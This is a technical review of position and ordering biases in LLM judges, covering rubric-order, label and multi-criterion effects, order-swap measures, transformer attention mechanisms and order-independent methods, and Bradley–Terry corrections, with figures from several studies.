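A five-point rubric needs ten orders for every score to appear twice in every position. If an answer deserves a 2, a judge that follows the descriptions will pick each position twice across the ten orders, and the same is true for any other score. An unbiased judge should therefore pick each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the answers are.

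The experiment covered six open models and four datasets: SummEval, MT-Bench, a second set of chatbot questions, and a set of short stories. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. All the judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias comes from the model.

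Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias, and neither did changing the temperature. Writing the rubric as continuous prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger. Including two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third, the largest reduction from any prompt. For most of the judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

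Averaging over several orders works better. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in agreement with human scores each strategy captured, counting ten balanced orders as 100%:

| Strategy | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| One order, ten runs | 8% |
| Three different orders | 70% |
| Five different orders | 87% |

Running one order ten times helped little because the judges were at temperature zero and gave mostly the same scores each time. The orders don't need to be carefully balanced. In 10 of 12 comparisons, ten random orders did as well as ten balanced ones, within the margin of error. Three to five random orders are enough for most purposes.

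The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Compared with ten runs in the normal order, using ten balanced orders raised correlation with human scores on SummEval by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B but only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B. Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. The relationship is fairly weak, since Gemma-3-27B gained only 0.027 on SummEval despite having the strongest bias there. Human raters also have their own biases, and a judge without position bias can still disagree with them for other reasons.

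Rubric order has a larger effect on which answer wins. In three of the datasets, each prompt had four competing answers. Xu and colleagues ranked them once by their average score over the balanced orders and once by their score in the normal order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This matters to a developer who uses the judge to pick the best of several answers or to reward a model during training.

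Place preference can't explain all of those changes, because GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no such preference, also changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Another likely reason is that averaging over ten orders breaks ties between whole-number scores. If so, some of the "changed" winners were originally tied for first.

### The names of the scores and the examples

The labels on the descriptions also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. They tested five judges at temperature zero. Letters changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%, and listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24%. Qwen3 8B was less stable, and the reversed list changed up to 46% of its scores. Most changes were small, and these percentages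 include any variation that would have appeared on an identical rerun.

Changing the rubric's layout can bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings. On one dataset, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.567 with the normal rubric, 0.584 with the reversed list, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts because of such results, but the gains are small and differ between judges. Roman numerals made Qwen3 8B less accurate on all four datasets.

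*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that subtracts the ordinary variation between runs. Seven judges scored answers with a normal rubric, with the same rubric again, and with a version in which 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. The researchers converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on an identical rerun and 80.8% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The two judges look about equally reliable after the reversal, but Gemma was far more sensitive to the direction of the scale, since its agreement fell by 16.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's fell by 4.3.

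Agreement was lower after the reversal than on a rerun in 34 of 35 judge-benchmark combinations. In 25 of them, the drop was clearly larger than chance and a small tolerance would allow. Averaging the scores from both directions raised accuracy on labelled pairs in 17 of 21 cases. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, because averaging two whole-number scores can produce half points.

Many prompts also include a sample answer with its score. In tests by Li, Dou and colleagues, adding a sample with full marks changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores, more than any change to the labels or their order, but accuracy with such a sample was at or near its best. Samples with scores from 1 to 4 were riskier because several judges tended to give other answers a similar score. A prompt with room for only one sample should use one that deserves full marks.

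### Several criteria in one prompt

To save time and money, users often ask the judge for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. The judge writes the scores one after another and reads the earlier ones before writing the next, so an early score can make later ones closer to it.

Stureborg and colleagues found that when GPT-4 scored four qualities of a summary in one reply, its score for one quality strongly influenced its scores for the others. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. They also tested GPT-3.5 with coherence at different places in the list. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and human scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.359 when it came third, and 0.368 when it came fourth.

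Xu and colleagues tested newer models by rotating the criteria in the same way as the score options. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average score depended on its position. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was usually 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when engagement was the first criterion and 0.25 below when it was the fourth. A judge without a bias among the score options can still have this one, so correcting one bias does not correct the other. Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 cases, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

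Checklists have the same problem. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging each item in a separate prompt with judging up to ten items together, using medical conversations. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of items, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Noise can't explain this, because repeated runs gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. The study also trained judges to match their own separate verdicts when given the whole list. On scientific questions, this raised the share of fully matching cases from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations.

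Separate prompts make each verdict independent of the other criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared separate prompts with a joint prompt on twelve judges, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each possible label equal weight. When the judges had to explain their verdicts, separate prompts scored 3.0 points lower than a joint prompt. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points. The other criteria may give a judge useful context, such as a reminder that truthfulness and relevance are different. Separate prompts are still the safer choice for users who need stable scores for each criterion, but it is worth checking their accuracy on the user's own task.

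### Comparing scores across prompts and judges

Rescaling does not make scores from different prompts comparable. A reader could easily mistake the four-point drop in GPT-5-mini's Arena-Hard scores between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales for a decline in the chatbot it was grading. The risk is greatest for open-ended questions. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's scores on their three scales, the average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for rating toxic language but only 0.74 for MT-Bench.

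Keeping the prompt fixed avoids this problem for a single judge, but not when a team switches judges. Suppose a team with a 1-to-5 rubric replaces Gemma-3-27B with GPT-OSS-20B. The old judge is biased towards the last option, which is a 5, and the new one is biased towards the first, which is a 1. Scores could fall even if the two models would otherwise give every answer the same score.

A team can measure the average shift by scoring the same sample of answers with the old and new set-ups. Subtracting that average corrects a chart of overall quality but not a ranking, because the shift differs from answer to answer. A ranking requires scoring all the answers again with the new set-up, preferably using several rubric orders.

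The 2023 worry about absolute scores was therefore justified, and it also applies to prompt changes. Reordering the rubric can change which answer scores highest, which suggests that the difference between how much two answers' scores shift is often large enough to decide between close competitors.

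## Position bias when two answers share a prompt

Comparing two answers avoids the trouble with score scales, because the judge doesn't have to write a number. But one answer has to come first in the prompt, and many judges change their verdict when the order changes.

### The order swap and its outcomes

An order swap tests for this by showing the judge the same two answers a second time in reverse order. If the judge may also call a tie, each pair of answers has one of four outcomes:

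| Outcome | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Consistent winner | Picks the same answer in both orders |
| Flip | Picks the same slot in both orders, so the winning answer changes |
| One-sided tie | Calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other |
| Double tie | Calls a tie in both orders |

Without a tie option, only the first two outcomes are possible. Reversing the order can't change the quality of either answer, so a flip shows that the judge made at least one mistake, even if nobody knows which answer is better. The test therefore needs no human labels. But it can't show that a judge is right, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never flips.

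Studies count these outcomes in different ways. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and produces 50 consistent winners, 15 flips, 20 one-sided ties and 15 double ties:

- The swap-flip rate is 15%.
- Position consistency, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, is 65%.
- Total order disagreement, which adds the one-sided ties to the flips, is 35%.
- Among the 65 pairs where the judge picked a winner both times, 23% are flips.

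A high flip rate is not enough to prove position bias. A judge that tossed a coin, with no ties allowed, would flip on half of all pairs, but half of those flips would favor the first slot and half the second. To show bias, the flips must also favor one slot over the other, or occur more often than chance variation between runs can explain. Researchers call a preference for the first slot primacy and a preference for the second slot recency.

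*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for each of these. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to 1, for a judge that always picks the second. The published formula simplifies to the number of flips toward the second slot minus the number toward the first, divided by the number of pairs. If 12 of the 15 flips above favored the first slot and 3 the second, the result would be −0.09. A score of 0 can be misleading because the coin-tossing judge would get it too.

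Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict. A judge that outputs A, A and B in three runs of the same prompt has a stability of 0.67 on that prompt.

### An early test on near-identical answers

Zheng and colleagues ran a swap test in 2023 on pairs of deliberately similar answers. GPT-3.5 answered each first-turn question in MT-bench twice, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders. A few of the judges' replies were unreadable, so the rows don't all add up to 100%.

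| Judge | Consistent | Favored first slot | Favored second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

All three judges strongly favored the answer in the first slot. That answer was also labeled "Assistant A", so the researchers repeated the test with different names. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of its remaining inconsistent verdicts favored the second slot, so much of its apparent position bias had come from the name. GPT-4's results barely changed.

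Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues warned that the examples might introduce new biases. They also called the test hard because even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. These judges are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Answers of more varied quality

Shi and colleagues used answers that differed more in quality. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on MT-bench and on DevBench, a benchmark for software development, and collected over 150,000 judgments. The judges always compared a model's answer with one from the small model Vicuna-13B on MT-bench and with a human's answer on DevBench. The table shows six of the judges.

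| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-bench | Position consistency, MT-bench | Preference fairness, MT-bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
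| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Shi and colleagues conclude from the high stability that position bias in capable judges is not a product of chance. This is true of the overall pattern, but not of every verdict that changes with the order. They measured stability over three runs, so if the judge has two possible verdicts, GPT-4's stability of 0.97 means that two runs of the same prompt disagree about 6% of the time. Its verdicts differed between the two orders on 18% of MT-bench pairs, so variation between runs could account for about a third of its inconsistency. The same calculation gives about half for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o gave almost the same verdict every time, so nearly all of its 24% inconsistency must come from the order.

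The direction of the bias depended on both the judge and the task. On DevBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned toward the second answer and GPT-4 toward the first, but on MT-bench Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference. The length of the question and answers had little effect on consistency.

Four of the judges also had to pick the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in every position. Consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of this drop occurs because the test is stricter, since the same answer now has to win three times. Random picks would pass 11% of the time, compared with 50% for two answers.

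The gap in quality between the answers affected consistency the most. Judges were most consistent when one model was clearly better than its opponent and least consistent when the two were close.

However, the way the study measured the gap guarantees some of this relationship. Shi and colleagues had no separate quality ratings, so they measured how far each model's win rate according to the judge was from 50%, counting every flip as a tie. If a judge flips on 80% of a model's comparisons, the win rate has to lie between 40% and 60% even if the model wins or loses all the rest, so frequent flips always produce a small gap. The trend is still plausible, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that found it with the gap between direct scores, but their data probably exaggerate its strength.

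### Summaries of equal length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when all the answers are close. Four large open models each summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs.

Length was the first obstacle, because the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in the original drafts. The researchers set a target of a tenth of the article's length, and a program counted the words in each draft and returned it for revision until it was within 10% of the target. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

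When the two summaries were nearly equal in length, their order had a large effect on which one the judge chose. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The prompt placed the article either before or after the summaries. The table shows how often each judge chose the same slot in both orders.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
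|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The total swap-flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B with the summaries first to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. Almost all of DeepSeek's flips favored the first slot, so it can't have been guessing at random, even though 53% is close to the rate for a coin toss.

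In seven of the eight settings, the judge favored the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when the article comes last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, and GPT-OSS-120B's preference was only one point with the summaries first. Three of the four judges reversed their preference when the article moved, so a finding that a judge favors the first answer may hold for only one prompt.

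The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap seem to reflect a real preference. Zarei and colleagues examined sets of three summaries of the same article where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, in which the judge prefers the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Picking winners at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets qualified, depending on the judge and layout.

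### A tie option and written reflection

When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the same prompt, letting the judge rate two summaries as equally good, total order disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. Flips became less common in seven of them, but the judges often chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but it chose "Equal" in only one of the two orders on another 26.4%.

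DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but with the article first, adding that option raised its flip rate from 53.2% to 69.8%. Mentioning the option made the model choose the first slot more often.

The researchers then asked for separate verdicts on four criteria: factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In one version, the judge first wrote a short analysis of each summary separately, without naming a winner. It then used both analyses to compare the summaries. The researchers reused the same two analyses when they swapped the order of the summaries, so the analyses could not depend on which summary came first.

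The table shows total order disagreement. The last column gives the share of comparisons with a consistent winner when the judge had both the tie option and the written analyses.

| Judge and layout | One overall verdict, no ties | By criterion, no ties or reflection | By criterion, ties and reflection | Consistent winner with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
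| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 40.3% | 26.7% → 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, article first | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, summaries first | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |

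In the row with an arrow, the first figure is for reflection alone and the second is for reflection with the tie option.

Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without either change, but that baseline was often worse than asking for one overall verdict. Compared with the simple forced choice, disagreement fell by 21% to 66% in seven settings and rose from 28.0% to 36.0% in the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is only rough, because one method gives verdicts on single criteria and the other on overall quality.

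Most of the agreement consists of double ties, which made up 51% to 67% of the comparisons. Only 9% to 29% had a consistent winner. Ties may be the right result for fluency and coherence, since large models rarely write clumsy summaries. The difficulty remained where the summaries did differ, which was in the facts they included. With both changes in place, the median disagreement was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency.

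The judges also differed in how consistent they were when they picked a winner in both orders. GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot both times, and therefore a different answer, in 42% to 51% of these cases, about as often as random choice would. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 7% to 21% of cases.

Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they can't say whether the extra ties were correct. A judge's settings also affect how often it calls a tie. In single runs with the overall-quality prompt, GPT-OSS-120B answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort.

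### Do close answers cause flips?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether judges flip more when answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that they do. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which judges flipped were hardly more alike in meaning than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868, where 1 means identical texts.

The difference between the two sets of answer pairs explains most of this. Shi and colleagues compared models of very different strength with one fixed opponent, so their data include both easy and hard pairs. Nearly all of Zarei's pairs are near-paraphrases. When every pair is that similar, and therefore hard to judge, similarity can't do much to predict which pairs flip.

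Similarity is also a poor measure of how much two answers differ in quality. Two summaries can share nearly all their wording even though one gets a key number wrong, and very different summaries can be equally good.

The expected pattern appears faintly even within this narrow range. In the three settings with the highest flip rates, the flipped pairs were more similar than the rest by 0.017 to 0.020. In the other five, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.007. The results are therefore compatible, since flips are more likely when the two answers are close, but closeness doesn't determine which pairs flip.

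### Newer judges on older summaries

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare 1,000 pairs of SummEval summaries in both orders, allowing ties and setting the temperature to zero. Their published percentages leave out pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, which makes the judges hard to compare. The table therefore gives shares of all 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other disagreement |
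|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7% | 27.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 79.4% | 11.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times on 794 pairs and the first slot both times on one. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because this judge was by far the most repeatable of the four in Ayyagari's tests, although those tests used different tasks.

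To measure the strength of the bias, Zhang and colleagues modeled each verdict as the sum of a quality difference and a push from position. Take an answer that is better than its rival by θ, and let β be the judge's push toward the first slot. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge prefers this answer are

2θ + 2β when it comes first, and 2θ − 2β when it comes second.

Judging two answers in only one order gives only the sum θ + β, so nobody can tell a good answer from a favorable slot. When the answers are judged in both orders, the difference between the two log-odds gives β. The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For two equally good answers, these correspond to odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1 in favor of the second slot. DeepSeek's estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

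These results also show that judges don't always favor the summary next to the article. The prompt in *BayesJudge* put the article first, followed directly by the first summary, but all three judges leaned toward the second summary.

Most of the judges in the two 2026 studies are small or inexpensive models, the kind people use to grade in bulk. Their flip rates may be higher than those of the strongest models of late 2026, but stronger models are not always more consistent. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o was less consistent than the older GPT-4 on both benchmarks.

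### How order gets into the computation

The judges in these studies are transformers, a type of neural network that stores a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. In the attention step, each token gathers information from other tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_k)

The query q_i represents the information relevant to token i, and the key k_j represents the information token j can provide. The sum stops at i because causal attention uses only the current token and those before it. The model therefore has no information about the second answer when it processes the first, but it can use the first when it processes the second, so swapping the answers changes the internal representation of both.

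Position encoding is the other source of order dependence. Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The product q_i · k_j then depends on how far apart the tokens are, and is usually larger when they are close together.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that causal attention and RoPE are the only two operations in a transformer that depend on token order. In a test with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, they found that causal attention generally favored distant text and RoPE favored nearby text.

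### What the theory derives

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, derived mathematically why causal attention favors early text. For example, if each of three tokens gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token, the third token is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. The second layer mixes these updated tokens, and the second token now contains half of the first, so the first token contributes to the third both directly and through the second. Its share of the third token is 33% after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three.

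The general theorem covers networks that consist only of causal attention with bounded weights. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, regardless of the text.

Position encoding works against this. For a simple encoding that reduces attention exponentially with distance, at a rate m per token, Wu and colleagues found that the greatest influence after t layers comes from text about

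x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. With 32 layers and m = 0.1, that is about 304 tokens. Doubling m to 0.2 brings it down to about 145, and adding layers moves it further back. RoPE has a weaker effect of the same kind.

In experiments on small networks, extra layers strengthened the preference for early items and position encoding weakened it, as the theory predicted. When the right answer in the training examples was always at the beginning or the end, networks with position encoding learned to favor both ends. The experiments used short artificial sequences and did not involve LLM judges.

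Real models don't collapse onto their first token, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why. In a real transformer, each layer adds the result of attention to what the token already contains, instead of replacing it. They represent a layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A is the matrix of attention weights, I leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the share that comes from attention. In the three-token example, this makes a large difference to the makeup of the third token after two layers:

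| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Mostly unchanged (λ = 0.2) | 13% | 12% | 75% |

The second row is slightly U-shaped, with the lowest share in the middle. Over many layers and longer texts, the competing pulls often produce a clearer U, in which the beginning and end of the text have more influence than the middle.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with measurements from ten pretrained models on up to three collections of text. They measured each token's influence by how much a small change to it would alter the probability of the predicted next token. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for attention alone. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, the theory correctly predicted the direction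 of the change in all 24 comparisons.

### Making the computation independent of order

If causal attention and position encoding are the only routes by which order can matter, changing both should remove position bias completely. The method PINE, from the 2024 paper on eliminating position bias, does this without any retraining:

1. It lets the tokens of each answer draw on the other answer, whichever comes first in the prompt. Within an answer, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, so the order of the words is preserved.
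2. It measures how relevant each answer is to the token being updated, using attention weights without position encoding.
3. It assigns new position numbers. A token in an answer treats its own answer as the last one. A token after both answers, such as the verdict, treats the more relevant answer as the nearer one.

None of these steps uses the original order of the answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if the inputs to a layer don't depend on the order, the outputs don't either. The token representations at the start of the network contain no information about the order, so no layer's output depends on it, and neither does the final verdict.

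Details of the method can introduce other biases. In early trials, summing relevance over all the tokens in an answer favored longer answers, so PINE divides the sum by the answer's length.

On pairs of reasoning answers from RewardBench, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. With it, Llama 3 70B did better than the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the comparison. The gain in accuracy is evidence that order had been causing real errors, not just changing verdicts on pairs that were equally good. But PINE requires control over the model's internal computation, so people who use a judge through a company's servers can't apply it and have to rely on outside remedies, such as combining the verdicts from both orders.

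The proof also covers only an answer's position in the prompt. If swapping the answers also moves the name "Assistant A" from one to the other, the text has changed, and a judge biased toward that name could still change its verdict.

### Why the direction varies

A judge's architecture explains how order can affect its verdict, but not which position it will favor. All the judges here presumably use causal attention and some form of position encoding, yet when the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second in a similar layout.

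One problem is that having more influence on the verdict doesn't necessarily help a summary, because its mistakes also have more influence and could make it lose. If more influence always helped, a U-shaped pattern would produce roughly the opposite of Zarei's results. When the summaries came before the article, the first summary was near the beginning of the prompt and should have had the advantage, but all four judges favored the second. When the article came first, the second summary was closest to the verdict, but three of the four judges favored the first.

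Judges might prefer the summary beside the article for a different reason. A judge has to check each summary against the article, and position encoding may make that easier over a short distance. This is a guess, and the opposite result in *BayesJudge* shows that it can't be the whole explanation. Training probably matters as well. Wu and colleagues showed that small networks pick up position preferences from their training data, and Claude-v1's preference for the name "Assistant A" also seems to be learned.

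Zarei and colleagues propose that judges fall back on position when they have to choose but can't find a difference in quality. Several results fit this idea. Flips were common on near-identical answers in 2023. For most of Zarei's judges, flips were concentrated on informativeness, where choosing required weighing different sets of facts. Pairs that received a double tie also had a higher average similarity (0.893) than pairs on which the judge picked winners (0.865).

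But a constant push toward one slot would also concentrate flips among close pairs, even if the judge has no special habit for close calls. *BayesJudge* models position as a push β that has the same strength in every comparison. If the judge always gives its more likely verdict, that verdict flips only when the quality difference θ is smaller in magnitude than β.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results fit the constant push better. The judge flipped on 79.5% of the SummEval pairs, although human raters scored the two summaries equally in only 14.7% of their judgments. Some of the human preferences must have been slight, since any difference in a rater's average score counted as a preference. Still, it is unlikely that four fifths of the pairs had no visible difference in quality, so position seems to have outweighed such differences for this judge.

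A test to separate the two explanations would need pairs whose quality difference is known in advance, such as summaries with one, two or five planted errors. A judge that uses position only as a fallback should stop flipping as soon as it can detect the errors, while a judge with a constant bias toward one position should keep flipping until the errors are serious enough to outweigh that bias.

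## Correcting for order and turning comparisons into scores

Even without access to a judge's internal computation, users can choose which answer comes first and how to combine the verdicts. With enough comparisons, they can also turn the verdicts into a score for each text.

### Three simple corrections

The correction that takes the least compute is to randomize the order of each pair, which needs only one call per pair. Over many pairs, each system appears in the slot the judge favors about equally often. Each verdict still depends on the order, so this works for comparing two chatbots overall but not for labeling individual pairs.

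A second method is to show each pair in both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times. Every disagreement becomes a tie. This is a cruder way to get ties than giving the judge an "Equal" option and asking for written reflection. It also doubles the number of calls and can leave few pairs with a winner. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 90.8% of SummEval pairs when the order was swapped, so at most 9.2% would have a winner.

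The third method also uses both orders but averages the judge's probabilities. Let p_ij be the probability that the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, and p_ji the probability that it prefers j when j comes first. The corrected probability that i is better is

p'_ij = ½ (p_ij + 1 − p_ji)

Averaging a judge's preference probabilities over both orders gives exactly 0.5 for every pair if the judge always picks the first slot. Averaging also keeps the strength of each preference, which is lost if a disagreement between the two orders is recorded as a tie. It requires two calls per pair and access to the token probabilities, or many repeated runs to estimate them.

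### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn wins and losses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every item i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The difference between two items' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the first item's probability of winning. Items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

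Because log-odds add, odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C 70% of the time (2.33 to 1), the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time. Real verdicts rarely fit this pattern exactly, so a program searches for the scores that make the full set of observed verdicts as likely as possible. The training loss for scorers that learn from preference pairs comes from the same formula.

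Position bias adds one term. When i comes first,

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j + κ)

A positive κ favors the first slot and a negative κ the second. *BayesJudge* uses the same model on a different scale, with κ equal to 2β.

### What averaging does to a difference in quality

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4, and the judge has a κ of 0.8.

| | Log-odds that A wins | Probability that A wins |
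|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.769 |
| A shown second | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.401 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.343 | 0.585 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| Judge without position bias | 0.4 | 0.599 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the true difference exactly, because κ is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Half the gap between the two log-odds is κ, here (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8. Averaging the probabilities gives too low a value for A. Because σ flattens near 0 and 1, κ raises A's chances in the favored slot by less than it lowers them in the other.

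All three simple corrections give A the same score, 0.585. With random order, A wins 58.5% of the time. With both orders and independently sampled verdicts, the judge picks A twice on 30.8% of tries, picks B twice on 13.9%, and picks each once on 55.3%. Counting each split as half a win also gives A 58.5%. The methods differ in cost and noise, but they all understate A's lead.

The loss is small here but grows quickly with the bias. If κ were 4, the average would be 0.507, and a real difference in quality would look almost like a tie.

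Averaging log-odds requires probabilities, and a few very confident verdicts can dominate the average because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. A change from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. Someone who has only the verdicts can estimate the scores and κ together with ordinary logistic regression. Both approaches assume that position bias is equally strong in every comparison.

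*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) points out that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose A scores one point above B, B scores one point above C, and κ is 2. Averaging gives A a 0.611 chance of beating B, B a 0.611 chance of beating C, and A a 0.741 chance of beating C. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities imply only 0.711 for the third. The three answers are still ranked correctly, so averaging does little harm when one judge compares every pair in both orders and the user wants only a ranking. The mismatch matters more when the user needs the size of the gaps or combines several judges.

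### Fitting scores to probabilities

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit treats a judge that slightly prefers A and a judge that is certain of A in the same way. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, use the probabilities instead. They treat each comparison as an "expert" with an opinion about the difference between two scores and multiply the opinions together, an approach called a product of experts. In its Bradley–Terry form, it works as follows:

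1. Read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" from the judge, and divide the first by their sum.
2. Do this in both orders and average the results with the formula for p'_ij.
3. Find the scores that maximize the product, over all compared pairs, of σ(s_i − s_j)^p' × (1 − σ(s_i − s_j))^(1 − p').

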